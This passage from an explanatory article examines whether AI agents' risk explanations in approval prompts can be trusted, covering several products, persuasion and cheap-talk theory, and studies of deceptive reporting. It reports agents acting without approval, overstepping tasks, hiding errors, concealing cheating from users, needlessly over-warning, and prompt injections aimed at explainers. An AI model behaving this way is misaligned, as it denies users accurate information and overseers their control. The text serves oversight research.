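# AI-written risk explanations in approval prompts: can an agent's account of its own action be trusted?

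## What an approval prompt shows and who writes it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. It can delete files, send messages and change settings on a user's behalf, and some of those actions are irreversible. Many products therefore make the agent stop before a consequential step and wait for a person to approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found approval at run time in 15 of them.

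An approval prompt is the screen or message that asks a user about a pending action, which is a tool call waiting for an answer. The prompt often shows the action alongside a risk explanation, a sentence or two written by a model about what the action does, why the agent needs it or what could go wrong. The explanation can help because the action may be hard to read. A chain of shell commands with unfamiliar flags means little to most people, and a user in a hurry may judge the explanation instead of the command. It therefore matters whether the explanation is right and who wrote it.

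### How a tool call becomes a question

A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request that names the tool and gives the inputs, which for a shell tool means the exact command. The program around the model reads the request, then runs it, refuses it, or pauses to ask the user for approval. If the program runs the request, it passes the output back to the model, which continues from there.

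In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a set of rules decides which requests reach the user. Anthropic documents three kinds of rule (deny, ask and allow). The program checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a broad ban on a command overrides a narrow exception to it. According to Anthropic, file reads need no approval by default, while shell commands and file edits do, except for a built-in list of read-only shell commands such as `ls` and `cat`. The program enforces these rules, so telling the model to be careful may change what it attempts but not what the program allows.

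The sample prompt in the documentation is for a shell command. Under the title "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell), the user sees the description "Run the test suite", then the command, `npm test`, then a line stating that the command requires approval. The user can say yes once, say yes and stop the program from asking about commands that begin with `npm test`, say yes and switch to auto mode, or say no. In auto mode, a classifier reviews later actions in the user's place.

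The description covers one command, but two of the three ways of agreeing also affect later actions. A saved rule for `npm test` applies in every future session in the same code repository. Anthropic (2026) added the offer to switch modes on 26 August, along with a tip on the prompt that points users to auto mode. On 18 August, the company had restricted the saved-rule option so that the prompt leaves out "don't ask again" whenever it cannot show in full what the user would be granting.

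Users can also attach a comment to their answer. If they approve, the program runs the command first and sends the comment to the model with the result, so "yes, but skip the database tests" reaches the model after those tests have run. If they refuse, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and the agent keeps working. In the main conversation, a refusal without a comment stops the agent.

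### The same moment in other products

Approval prompts differ in other products, and one product has none. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set up each agent in a clean environment, connected a Gmail account or granted access to a local folder where the product allowed it, and gave the agent tasks under every available setting. Then they revoked the access and checked whether the agent had actually lost it. A feature request on the forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes its prompt from a user's perspective (*Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*). The table draws on these two sources and on Anthropic's documentation.

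| Product | What the user can choose | When an action runs without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes once; yes with a saved rule; yes with a switch to auto mode; no | Under an allow rule, for listed read-only commands, when the auto-mode classifier approves, or in a mode that skips prompts |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Always allow", and sometimes under "Needs approval" |
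| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | Grant access to a folder, or permission to delete in it, when the agent asks | After the grant, including when the user reopens the old session |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | Answer each request, or turn on a model reviewer | With the reviewer on, which then covers every tool in the session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Answer each request; no approval in advance | Never, for actions that fall under a permission |
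| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | Nothing | Always |
| Cursor | Run once, Allow always or Skip | After "Allow always", or when its classifier does not pause the command |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the call was tagged as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. That answer is a model's account of its own action, and the researchers could not confirm it in the walkthrough. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times across June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by disabling the tool. The episode seems to conflict with the statement by Wang and colleagues that no deployed system trusts a language model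 alone to decide whether an action is safe.

In Claude Cowork, the prompt asking for permission to delete files was itself misleading about how long that permission lasted. Its warning implied that the permission would end when the user started a new task, but the old session kept it and could use it again when reopened. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it inside the app.

According to a forum reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff, Cursor's card shows only why the classifier paused a command, not what the command does. The user who opened the thread wanted an Explain button that would break a command down by program and flag, because chained commands forced them to stop and look up each part elsewhere. The reply suggested pasting the command into a separate chat. That works, but the user has to leave the prompt, and the second chat has none of the task's history unless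 the user pastes that in too.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers and developers had proposed between 2024 and 2026. Most are designed to avoid asking the user for approval. Six let people write their rules in plain language, and another five predict the rules from the user's request or the state of the task, without explicit user input on permissions. Only three ask the user about actions as they come up. Six of the 21 clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allow in some form. None combined low effort for the user with formally grounded rules and enforcement that gives the same result every time.

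The survey classifies settings and enforcement but does not grade wording, so it doesn't show how good the explanations in these products are. It also covers closed products from only two companies over a few weeks, and such products change fast. Still, the draft email is enough to show that a user who reads every prompt carefully can miss actions that never produced one.

### Four possible writers

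The explainer is whatever writes the risk explanation. There are four candidates, and they differ mainly in what information they have.

The model that proposed the pending action (the acting model) can write the text in the same turn, as one more field of its request. "Run the test suite" was almost certainly written this way, since a program that matches command text against rules can't determine what `npm test` is for. The acting model can draw on the conversation, including the user's instructions, the files it has read, and the output of earlier commands, so it is better placed than any other explainer to explain why the action came up. But a mistake behind a bad command will usually carry over into the explanation, as will a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file for the agent to read. The explanation may also reflect self-attribution bias,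 a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

Alternatively, the program can send the command to the same model in a separate call that includes only the excerpt of the conversation its developers chose. This removes some of the conversation's influence on the explanation, but also much of the evidence needed to assess the command. If the excerpt omits the user's request, the model cannot detect that the command goes beyond it.

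Another model can write the explanation, though it too depends on what the program sends. This is appealing because its errors may differ from the acting model's, but how much they differ is a separate question. Wang and colleagues warn of a circular dependency, in which an attacker who can manipulate the agent through injected text may be able to manipulate the model that guards it in the same way.

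Finally, ordinary program code can fill in a template. The line "This command requires approval" needs no model. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a card for edits to the data behind an artifact (a page the agent has published). The card shows the number of documents and who can open the page, which also needs no model. Code reports such facts the same way every time, and text on a web page can't manipulate how it reports them. But it can't explain why the agent proposed the action, and a fixed sentence can still be false, as Cowork's warning shows.

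### Accuracy, faithfulness and calibration

An explanation is accurate if it correctly describes the action's effects and risks. It is faithful if it states the considerations that actually produced the action. People tend to use "honest" for both, but an explanation can be either one without the other.

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a failing build to pass. The build fails because of a test that the user has just added to an existing file and not yet recorded in Git, the version-control system. The agent proposes `git restore tests/` with the text "Permanently discards edits in tests/ that Git has not recorded. I need a clean copy to compare against." This explanation is accurate about the command's effects but unfaithful to the agent's reason for choosing it, which was that discarding the new test would make the build pass.

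Suppose the agent proposes `rm -rf build/` and writes, "Deletes generated files so that I can rebuild from scratch; you lose nothing." The explanation is faithful, because this is why the agent proposed the command. But it is inaccurate, because the command would also delete a configuration file that a colleague wrote by hand and keeps in that folder.

Accuracy matters most to the person at the prompt, who will have to live with the command's effects. Faithfulness also matters, because the agent's real reason is sometimes the only warning. A user who learned why the agent wanted a clean `tests/` folder would have refused a command that otherwise looks like routine cleanup. Faithfulness is much harder to check than accuracy, because the user can look inside `build/` but has no comparable way to inspect what led the model to a command.

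A risk label is calibrated if its stated level matches how often actions with that label turn out to be harmful. Formally, P(harm | label = L) = r(L), where r(L) is the rate of harm assigned to label L. If "low" means one harmful action in a thousand, about ten of every 10,000 actions labelled "low" should be harmful. Labels such as LOW and HIGH can't be tested for calibration until someone assigns rates to them, but harm should still become more frequent from LOW through MEDIUM to HIGH. Calibration alone is not enough. If one action in a hundred is harmful, putting "1% risk" on every prompt is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users identify the harmful action.

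A reader with calibrated trust relies on an explanation when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output or account when it is wrong. Two rates measure how well reviewers sort actions. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden actions that they approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, permitted actions that they approve. Suppose five of 100 pending actions are harmful, and a reviewer approves 93 of the 100, including three of the harmful ones. The legitimate approval rate is 90 out of 95, or about 95%, and the unsafe approval rate is three out of five, or 60%. The overall approval rate of 93% doesn't show that the reviewer approved most of the harmful actions. A reviewer who approves everything gets 100% on both rates.

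Two more terms help explain why people drift towards pressing yes every time. Verification cost is the time and effort it takes a user to check whether an explanation is true. Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt that comes from seeing it many times. An explanation can make a command quicker to read without being any quicker to verify, in which case it only saves the user reading time.

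### A structured explainer, field by field

In Claude Code versions before 2.1.257, according to Anthropic, users could press Ctrl+E on an approval prompt for a Bash or PowerShell command to see a model-generated explanation. The feature existed by 9 January 2026, when a changelog entry recorded an adjustment to its risk ratings. Anthropic removed it on 1 September 2026 and gave no reason in the changelog. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (2026) places version 2.1.257 in the same few days. Prompts still show a shorter description above the command.

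The retired feature is still worth studying because its design is unusually explicit about what a risk explanation should contain. The details come from *utils/permissions/permissionExplainer.ts*, a file in an unofficial mirror of Claude Code's source code from April 2026. Because the mirror is unofficial, it carries less weight than the changelog, and the code may have changed before the feature was removed. In that version, the program made a separate call to the session's main model, although a comment in the file names Haiku, Anthropic's small model. The model had to fill in a form with four required fields.

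An approval prompt describes what the command does in one or two sentences. That is plenty for `ls`, but a pipeline of five programs has to be summarised to fit, and summaries emphasise the intended effect over side effects.

The instruction asked for why "YOU" are running the command, in a sentence that starts with "I". A fresh call wrote that sentence from an excerpt. It had not chosen the command, so it could not really report a motive, and what looked like testimony to the user was closer to a reconstruction. The explanation might well have been correct, but the required "I" made it seem more authoritative than it was.

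The model's instructions limited its description of **what could go wrong** to under 15 words, so it had room for one hazard and had to choose which. Such a limit is most likely to squeeze out conditions ("harmless unless the variable points at production") and admissions of ignorance ("the script's contents are unknown"). The code checked only that the field contained text, so it would have accepted a longer warning.

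The **risk level** had to be LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The program rejected any other value, although it did not enforce the word limit. The form glossed LOW as "safe dev workflows", MEDIUM as "recoverable changes" and HIGH as "dangerous/irreversible". These glosses do not form a single scale, because LOW is defined by the type of activity, MEDIUM by whether the user can recover, and HIGH by either danger or permanence. None covers how likely harm is. A routine release script that overwrites a live website is a development workflow and possibly irreversible, so it could fit both LOW and HIGH. The form had no option for "cannot tell", so a model with too little information still had to choose a level.

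Anthropic's January adjustment to this last field was meant to stop the explainer from rating routine development work as medium risk. Its examples were fetching and rebasing in Git, `npm install`, tests and pull requests. The reason was presumably that people learn to ignore warnings if they see one on every test run. But `npm install` and test commands run code stored elsewhere, and how dangerous they are depends on that code. A lower rating for all routine work is right most of the time, but it doesn't reflect the risk of the particular action being approved.

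According to *utils/permissions/permissionExplainer.ts*, the program sent the explainer the tool's name and input, a description if there was one, and at most 1,000 characters from the acting model's last three messages, excluding its private reasoning. It sent no user messages, no output from earlier commands and no file contents beyond what the input or those messages included. The explainer could therefore describe the command as written and repeat the acting model's recent account of its purpose, but it had little information that could contradict that account. The program logged each explanation's risk level and response time, but those records alone were not enough to determine whether actions labelled LOW were safe.

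### `npm test`, worked through

The harmless-looking command in Anthropic's sample prompt, `npm test`, runs a script. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, looks up the "test" entry in a project file named `package.json` and runs whatever it finds there. If the file also has a "pretest" entry, npm runs that first, without further notice.

In a hypothetical project, "test" starts an ordinary test runner and "pretest" runs a script, `reset-db.js`. The script connects to whichever database an environment variable points to, drops every table and loads sample data. The variable usually points to a throwaway database on the developer's laptop. Today it points to the team's shared staging database, because the developer was debugging there this morning and forgot to change the variable back.

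Suppose an agent finishes an edit and proposes `npm test`, which in this project will wipe the team's database. The agent attaches the description "Run the test suite". The four-field form might instead have contained "Runs the project's automated tests", "I need to check that my change works", "Tests may fail or take several minutes" and a LOW risk rating. None of these sentences is false, and the statement of purpose may be entirely faithful, but none of them mentions the database.

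The text doesn't show that a "pretest" step will run, that this step deletes data, or which database it will reach. It also leaves out that the scripts run with the user's own access to files and the network, unless the user has sandboxed them. If the user picks "don't ask again", the text doesn't explain that the saved rule matches the words `npm test`. Those words stay the same when someone edits `package.json`, so a later run may do something new without prompting the user.

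The four explainers could have reported different things. The acting model may have read `package.json` earlier in the task, but a ten-word description had no room for the "pretest" line. It is less likely to have opened `reset-db.js`, and it would have the variable's value only if an earlier command had printed it. A separate call with 1,000 characters of recent chat would have had only the command and perhaps a remark about checking the edit. Another model would have done better only if the program sent it the two files. Program code could have printed both `package.json` entries and the database's address under the command, but it could not have recognized that the address was a problem. The developer would have recognized the problem on seeing the address, but "Run the test suite" gave them no reason to think of it.

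## Theory: when an agent gains by understating risk

In the `npm test` example, the description "Run the test suite" left out a database wipe, though nobody meant to hide it. An explainer that gains whenever the user says yes could write the same description to get approval. Economists have long studied situations in which one party knows more, another decides, and the two want different things. They have worked out fairly exactly how much the deciding party can learn, and most of their results apply to approval prompts.

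### The approval threshold

Suppose that approving a safe action gains the user B, approving a harmful one loses the user L, and refusing is worth zero. If the user puts the probability of harm at p, approval is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, which is positive when p is below B/(B + L). With B = 1 and L = 19, that threshold is 5%. If L is instead 999 times B, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the user should refuse whenever p is higher.

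In this model, a risk explanation matters only if it moves the user's estimate across the threshold. A user whose estimate rises from 1% to 4% after reading a warning still approves. The model leaves out a third option, stopping to investigate.

### What an approval-seeking explainer would write

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far one party can influence another who fully understands the first party's motives. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. A perfect investigation would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty,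 which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent.

Here an agent takes the prosecutor's place and earns 1 for each approval and nothing for a refusal. ("Earns" refers to whatever the agent's training or product design rewards, and does not imply that the agent has feelings or plans.) The user has the 5% threshold from above.

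If 3% of pending actions are harmful, a user with no further information approves all of them. No label can improve on that for the agent, so putting "low risk" on every prompt is optimal. An informative label would leave the agent worse off, because the user would start refusing the harmful actions.

If 20% of actions are harmful, a user with no information refuses everything, so the agent has to reveal something. Out of 1,000 actions, it can label all 800 safe ones "low risk", along with enough harmful ones to make up 5% of the actions with that label. If x is the share of harmful actions it labels "low risk", then 0.2x / (0.8 + 0.2x) = 0.05, which gives x = 4/19, about 21%, or 42 of the 200 harmful actions. The user approves 842 actions, about 84%, and refuses the other 158.

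| Labels | Approval rate, 3% harmful | User's average payoff, 3% harmful | Approval rate, 20% harmful | User's average payoff, 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.40 | 0% | 0 |
| Always accurate | 97% | 0.97 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Chosen to maximise approval | 100% | 0.40 | 84% | 0 |

In the 20% case, the approval-maximising labels leave the user almost no better off than refusing everything. The user gains 800 from the 800 safe approvals and loses 798 from the 42 harmful ones. Yet the label is calibrated, so a product could truthfully state that 5% of its "low risk" actions turn out harmful, and a calibration audit would find nothing wrong.

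The unsafe approval rate is 21% when 20% of actions are harmful and 100% when only 3% are, so the labels are least informative where harm is rare.

Real base rates are probably closer to the 3% case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than its predecessor did, though at low absolute rates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the highest of those rates as about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. That rate is per task rather than per pending action, and it omits harm from actions the user requested, like the test run that wipes a database. Because products let many of the safest actions through without a prompt, the harmful share among the rest should be higher. Even so, at everyday stakes the theory predicts empty reassurance more often than a careful mixture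 of true and false labels. When the stakes are high, it predicts the mixture again. With a threshold of 0.1% and a base rate of 0.25%, the agent would call about 40% of harmful actions "low risk".

### Can a language model commit to a labelling rule?

The 84% figure depends on what Kamenica and Gentzkow call commitment. The sender chooses a rule before seeing the case, the receiver knows the rule, and the sender cannot alter the result. They consider this assumption reasonable when the law requires disclosure, when an organisation sets its policy in advance, as a school does with its grading scheme, or when others can check the results later.

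Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue that the assumption does not fit language models, which write their advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. That seems mostly right, because the user cannot inspect a model's rule for labeling actions, and a new model version or a reworded instruction can suddenly change it. But a released model has fixed weights and labels many actions, so in a sense its rule exists before any user sees a prompt.

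*Friend or Foe* (2025) uses a weaker kind of commitment, taken from earlier work by Lin and Liu. The receiver can check only how often each message appears, and an announced rule is credible if the sender would not gain by switching to another rule with the same frequencies. Anyone with an approval log could run that check. It would be enough for an agent that gains equally from every approval, since swapping a safe action for a harmful one under the same label earns nothing extra. It would fail for an agent that gains more from the harmful action. In the earlier example of the failing build, discarding the user's new test was the quickest way to finish. An agent could label that command "low risk" and a harmless command "high risk" without changing the totals.

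Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than commitment. So 84% is the most the agent can achieve with a user who knows the base rate and reasons correctly from it, but a user who takes "low risk" at face value may approve everything.

### When any label costs nothing to write

An agent that gains only from approval, and cannot commit in advance to how it will report risk, would write "low risk" whatever it had seen. A user who understands this ignores the label and decides by the base rate, approving everything at 3% and refusing everything at 20%. Game theorists call such uninformative messages babbling. Babbling can occur in cheap talk, which is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs and cannot be checked. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, no outcome better than babbling is possible when the two parties'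 interests are exactly opposed, but full honesty is possible when their interests coincide.

Most agents and users have interests that only partly align. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a sender in this position reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The further apart the interests are, the fewer and wider the intervals.

A numerical version carries over easily to risk labels. Let a number between 0 and 1 measure how much caution an action deserves, with all values equally likely. The user wants to apply exactly that much caution and the agent would prefer b less, and each one's loss grows as the square of the distance from their preferred level. The labels can then divide the scale into at most −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b) intervals, rounded up. For b = 0.08 this gives three, as in a form that offers LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. But each interval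 is 4b wider than the next riskier one, so LOW covers the bottom 65% of the scale, MEDIUM the next 33%, and HIGH only the top 1.3%. A user should therefore believe HIGH from such an agent and read very little into LOW. Once b reaches 0.25, only one interval is left and the label gives the user no information about the risk.

Language models do not play this game as the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told eight models the true number, their own bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias, and rarely gave an interval. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. Lack of ability does not explain this, since Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of messages once the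 researchers told it how many intervals there should be.

This is only partly reassuring. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical procedure that had learned to subtract the bias, so vagueness would not have helped the sender. A person who took the reported number at face value would have been wrong by the full bias every time.

Claims about purpose are the clearest example of cheap talk in an approval prompt. "I need a clean copy to compare against" takes no effort to write, and the user can't check it. Its value as evidence depends on how far the agent's incentives diverge from the user's, and fluent wording doesn't increase that value. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) makes the related point that because AI output can look competent without being accurate, the person who receives it has to check it.

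### Checkable claims and the meaning of silence

By contrast, a sender that can stay silent but cannot lie ends up disclosing what it knows. *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (Jiang, 2023) illustrates this with firms whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If investors price a silent firm at the average, 1/2, every firm worth more than that gains by disclosing its value. The remaining silent firms average 1/4, so those worth between 1/4 and 1/2 disclose as well. Investors then price silent firms at 1/8, and the process continues until every firm has disclosed. Grossman and Milgrom each published the result in 1981.

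Suppose an approval prompt had a line for the data a command can delete, which the agent could leave blank but could not fill in falsely. The user should treat a blank as the worst case. An agent with a harmless command would then have good reason to fill in the line, so a blank would be a warning. The user therefore doesn't need an honest agent for checkable facts, as long as they assume the worst when information is missing.

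Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for full disclosure: the receiver must know that the sender has the information, and the sender must be able to disclose it without giving anything up. Neither holds for `npm test`. The acting model may never have opened `reset-db.js`, so the user can't tell whether it is withholding a risk or doesn't know about it. Under a tight word limit, each fact the model includes also leaves less room for others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds an exception for senders who are unsure what their audience prefers. An agent often doesn't know whether a user would mind losing a database.

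Some claims are also easier to check than others. The user could have read `package.json` in a few seconds, but would have needed longer to follow the script and find the variable's current value. A claim that nobody has time to verify works much like cheap talk. A product can make such a claim checkable by having program code print the fact beside the explanation.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* ranks cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion from least to most trustworthy. The 20% example doesn't support ranking persuasion highest, because persuasion left the user with an average payoff of zero, while full disclosure would have been worth 0.80.

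### How training could create the incentive

The argument so far assumes that the agent gains from approval. Training can create this incentive without developers intending it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and agents often get one score for a whole task. If a refusal stops the task and a finished task scores well, training reinforces whatever wording came before the approval, whether or not it was true. This can happen only if the training tasks allow a person, or a program standing in for one, to refuse.

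*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in agents' reports on finished work, where a single score at the end can reinforce intermediate steps that nobody has checked. The paper suggests two possible causes of false completion reports. Graders may reward a convincing summary, so that an agent gets a lower score for admitting a gap. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. The scores would then never have separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only when the work gets tedious. Neither explanation involves a wish to deceive, and the paper did not test either one.

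*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and training steers the model towards what they prefer. In the paper, the raters see only part of what happened. In the simplest example, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer and the rater reads the log. A failed installation leaves an error in the log unless the agent has added `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages. A rater who sees no error may assume that the agent never attempted the installation, and score the run above one with a visible failure. Training on those scores teaches the agent to hide errors.

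Lang and colleagues compare each run's true value, G, with the value it appears to have to the rater, G_obs. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G). A policy (a way of behaving) shows **deceptive inflation** relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher. The definition does not refer to the agent's beliefs or aims.

They then prove a theorem for cases in which the same events always look the same to the rater. A policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, when compared with a policy that is actually best but doesn't look it. Overjustification is their term for giving up real value to avoid being underrated. Their example is an agent that prints long installation logs nobody wants, because a suspicious rater would take a short log as a sign that it had skipped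 the work.

The rater's suspicion has the same effect here as the investors' distrust of silent firms. A rater who treats a clean log as a likely cover-up removes the reward for hiding errors. In the simulations, the learned behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. If the rater is too suspicious, however, the agent pads its log instead.

The theorem does not fully apply to approval prompts. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends on the state of the world and not on what the agent says, but the agent writes the risk explanation in an approval prompt. This assumption probably makes the problem look milder than it is, since an agent that writes the account itself has more control over what the rater sees than one that can only suppress error messages. They also assume that the rater doesn't know which policy produced the run. An ideal reasoner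 who knew the policy and the environment exactly would score the policy's runs correctly on average.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism on language models in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They trained three small models to answer questions with a search tool while the models also had access to a forbidden source of correct answers. The reward depended only on the visible outcome. The models used the forbidden source in under 1% of cases before training and in at least 99.7% afterwards. In 5% to 15% of cases, they also presented what they had found there as ordinary search results. The researchers state that such training pushed deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but their results are more mixed. In a role-playing task where the agent had something to confess, the largest model's deception rate fell from 69% to 31%.

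Two papers tried to fix the feedback. *RLHS* (2025) has raters judge an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences, so that they can take into account any harm a reassuring falsehood causes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes training the reward model, the program that learns to predict raters' scores, only on what the raters saw. If its training data also includes errors that were hidden from the raters, it learns to associate hidden errors with high scores.

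### Honesty training, reputation and penalties

An incentive is only one influence on what a model writes, and developers also train models to be honest. Economic theory can account for both. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from senders who can lie without penalty to senders who cannot lie at all, with senders in between who lose something each time they lie. An agent won't call a harmful action "low risk" if it would lose more by lying than it would gain from approval.

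Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gave models a goal that conflicted with honest reporting. A version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful reported a false value in 93% of runs, and in 99% when the instructions stressed the goal. The ordinary GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the instructions stressed the goal. The incentive alone was therefore a poor predictor of the ordinary model's behaviour, but 21% is still a high rate, and seven times the rate without the added pressure.

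Honesty training also tends to target individual sentences, but an explanation can mislead without containing a false one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims encourages omission. It recommends grading the report separately from the task, and comparing overstated, faithful and over-hedged reports of the same work. An agent that omits information but never lies is like the silent firms. This is tolerable if users distrust silence, but an explanation such as "Run the test suite" doesn't look like silence.

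Reputation also gives the agent a reason to be honest, because a user who catches one false label may ignore all later ones. In the 20% case, the agent gets 80% of its prompts approved if its labels are accurate and none if the user ignores them. If each future prompt counts 99% as much as the one before it, the later approvals are worth about 79 immediate ones. A 1.3% chance of losing them would therefore outweigh the gain from one false label.

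In the 3% case, threatening to ignore the labels doesn't deter the agent, because a user who ignores them goes back to approving everything, and the agent does slightly better than it did with accurate labels. To punish the agent, the user would have to refuse good actions or abandon the product. Reputation is therefore weakest as a deterrent where harm is rare. The reputation at stake is also mainly the developer's, and it can affect what the model writes only if the developer builds it into training.

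Users must also find out that they were misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser over five rounds. When participants learned the right answer after each round, a consistently helpful adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Users may not notice a deleted file for weeks, and by then few will remember the agent's risk label.

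Penalties for harm reduce the agent's gain from understating risk. Suppose someone traces a harmful action back to the agent with probability q, and the agent then loses h. The agent gains from getting a harmful action approved only if qh is less than 1. If people trace one harmful action in ten, a penalty above 10 removes the conflict of interest, and labeling risk accurately becomes the agent's best choice.

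Li and colleagues prove a similar condition for training. Honesty is optimal if the expected penalty for proven deception exceeds what the agent gains by deceiving a rater with a limited view. In their experiment, a second model searched the full record for deception, a third checked its accusations, and both the agent and the accuser kept learning. The agent's use of the forbidden source fell to zero. The result depended heavily on the checker. When the researchers removed a simple test of whether the quoted evidence appeared in the record, the checker upheld about half of the faulty accusations. An agent has little reason to change if it is punished as readily when innocent as when guilty, and this one used the forbidden source 99.86% of the time.

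### The incentive to over-warn

Penalties can also lead an agent to overstate risk. If the agent or its developer is blamed for harm after "low risk" but not after "high risk", a warning works like a waiver, because the user was warned and approved anyway. Marking every prompt "high risk" gives the user no information, just as marking every prompt "low risk" would. At a 3% base rate, a user who understands this approves everything in either case, so the agent avoids blame without losing approvals.

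At a 20% base rate, over-warning leads users to refuse everything, because they learn nothing from the labels. At 3%, it can still lead them to refuse safe actions if they take warnings literally at first, until habituation sets in. These refusals affect developers too. Anthropic's January 2026 adjustment corrected for over-warning by lowering its explainer's ratings for routine work. OpenAI has also treated needless caution as a fault. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, its safety report on that model, lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours measured.

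A given product may therefore understate or overstate risk, depending on whether lost approvals or blame for harm it didn't flag has worse consequences. Theory alone doesn't settle which is worse, and the answer may differ between the model's training, the developer's legal position and the design of the prompt.

### One misleading sentence, three possible causes

Suppose the agent in the `npm test` example writes "Low risk: runs the test suite", and the command deletes the database. The cause could be an incentive, if the model had read `reset-db.js` but training had made it less likely to mention deletion because users refused requests that did. It could also be an honest misjudgement, if the model never opened the script or opened it and underestimated the danger. Self-attribution bias would count as honest misjudgement, since it can arise without any gain to the model. Or a third party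 could have used a prompt injection, such as a comment in a downloaded package that instructs AI agents to describe its test script as safe.

The user sees the same words in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More context helps a model that didn't know about the script, but it doesn't fix a bad incentive and may make manipulation easier, because every extra file is another place to hide an instruction. Changing the reward doesn't give the model information it lacks. Keeping untrusted text away from the explainer stops the planted comment from influencing it, but also withholds evidence that an honest explainer could have used.

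Experimenters can test whether ignorance explains an agent's misreporting by changing only the incentive. If the agent then behaves differently, ignorance can't explain the difference. *DecepEval* (2026) ran agents on tasks with and without an incentive to misreport. In one coding task, the agent understood that a defect remained, but after a warning that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty, it used limited test results to overstate how much it had finished. In another task, the agent acted on outdated information when an update would have meant losing a reward, but carried the update through to the end when it had no incentive to misreport.

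When developers can read a model's private reasoning, it can also help them tell concealment from error. According to Forkast, a news site, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol often left cheating strategies out of its summaries for users while calling them cheating in its reasoning. This suggests concealment, since a model that had misjudged its own action would have misdescribed it in both places. It doesn't show what caused the concealment, because a planted instruction could produce the same mismatch.

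## Experiments on models: how accurately they judge and report their own actions

Self-attribution bias, a model's leniency towards its own actions, can make a risk explanation too reassuring even if the agent gains nothing from approval and nobody has tampered with its input. The main evidence comes from experiments in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), in which a model rates the same action in different parts of a conversation.

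### One action in three formats

A conversation with a language model consists of user turns, which contain what the user sent, and assistant turns, which contain what the model wrote. The model has only this text as evidence of who wrote what, so if a program inserts a patch (a proposed change to code) into an assistant turn, the patch looks like the model's own earlier work.

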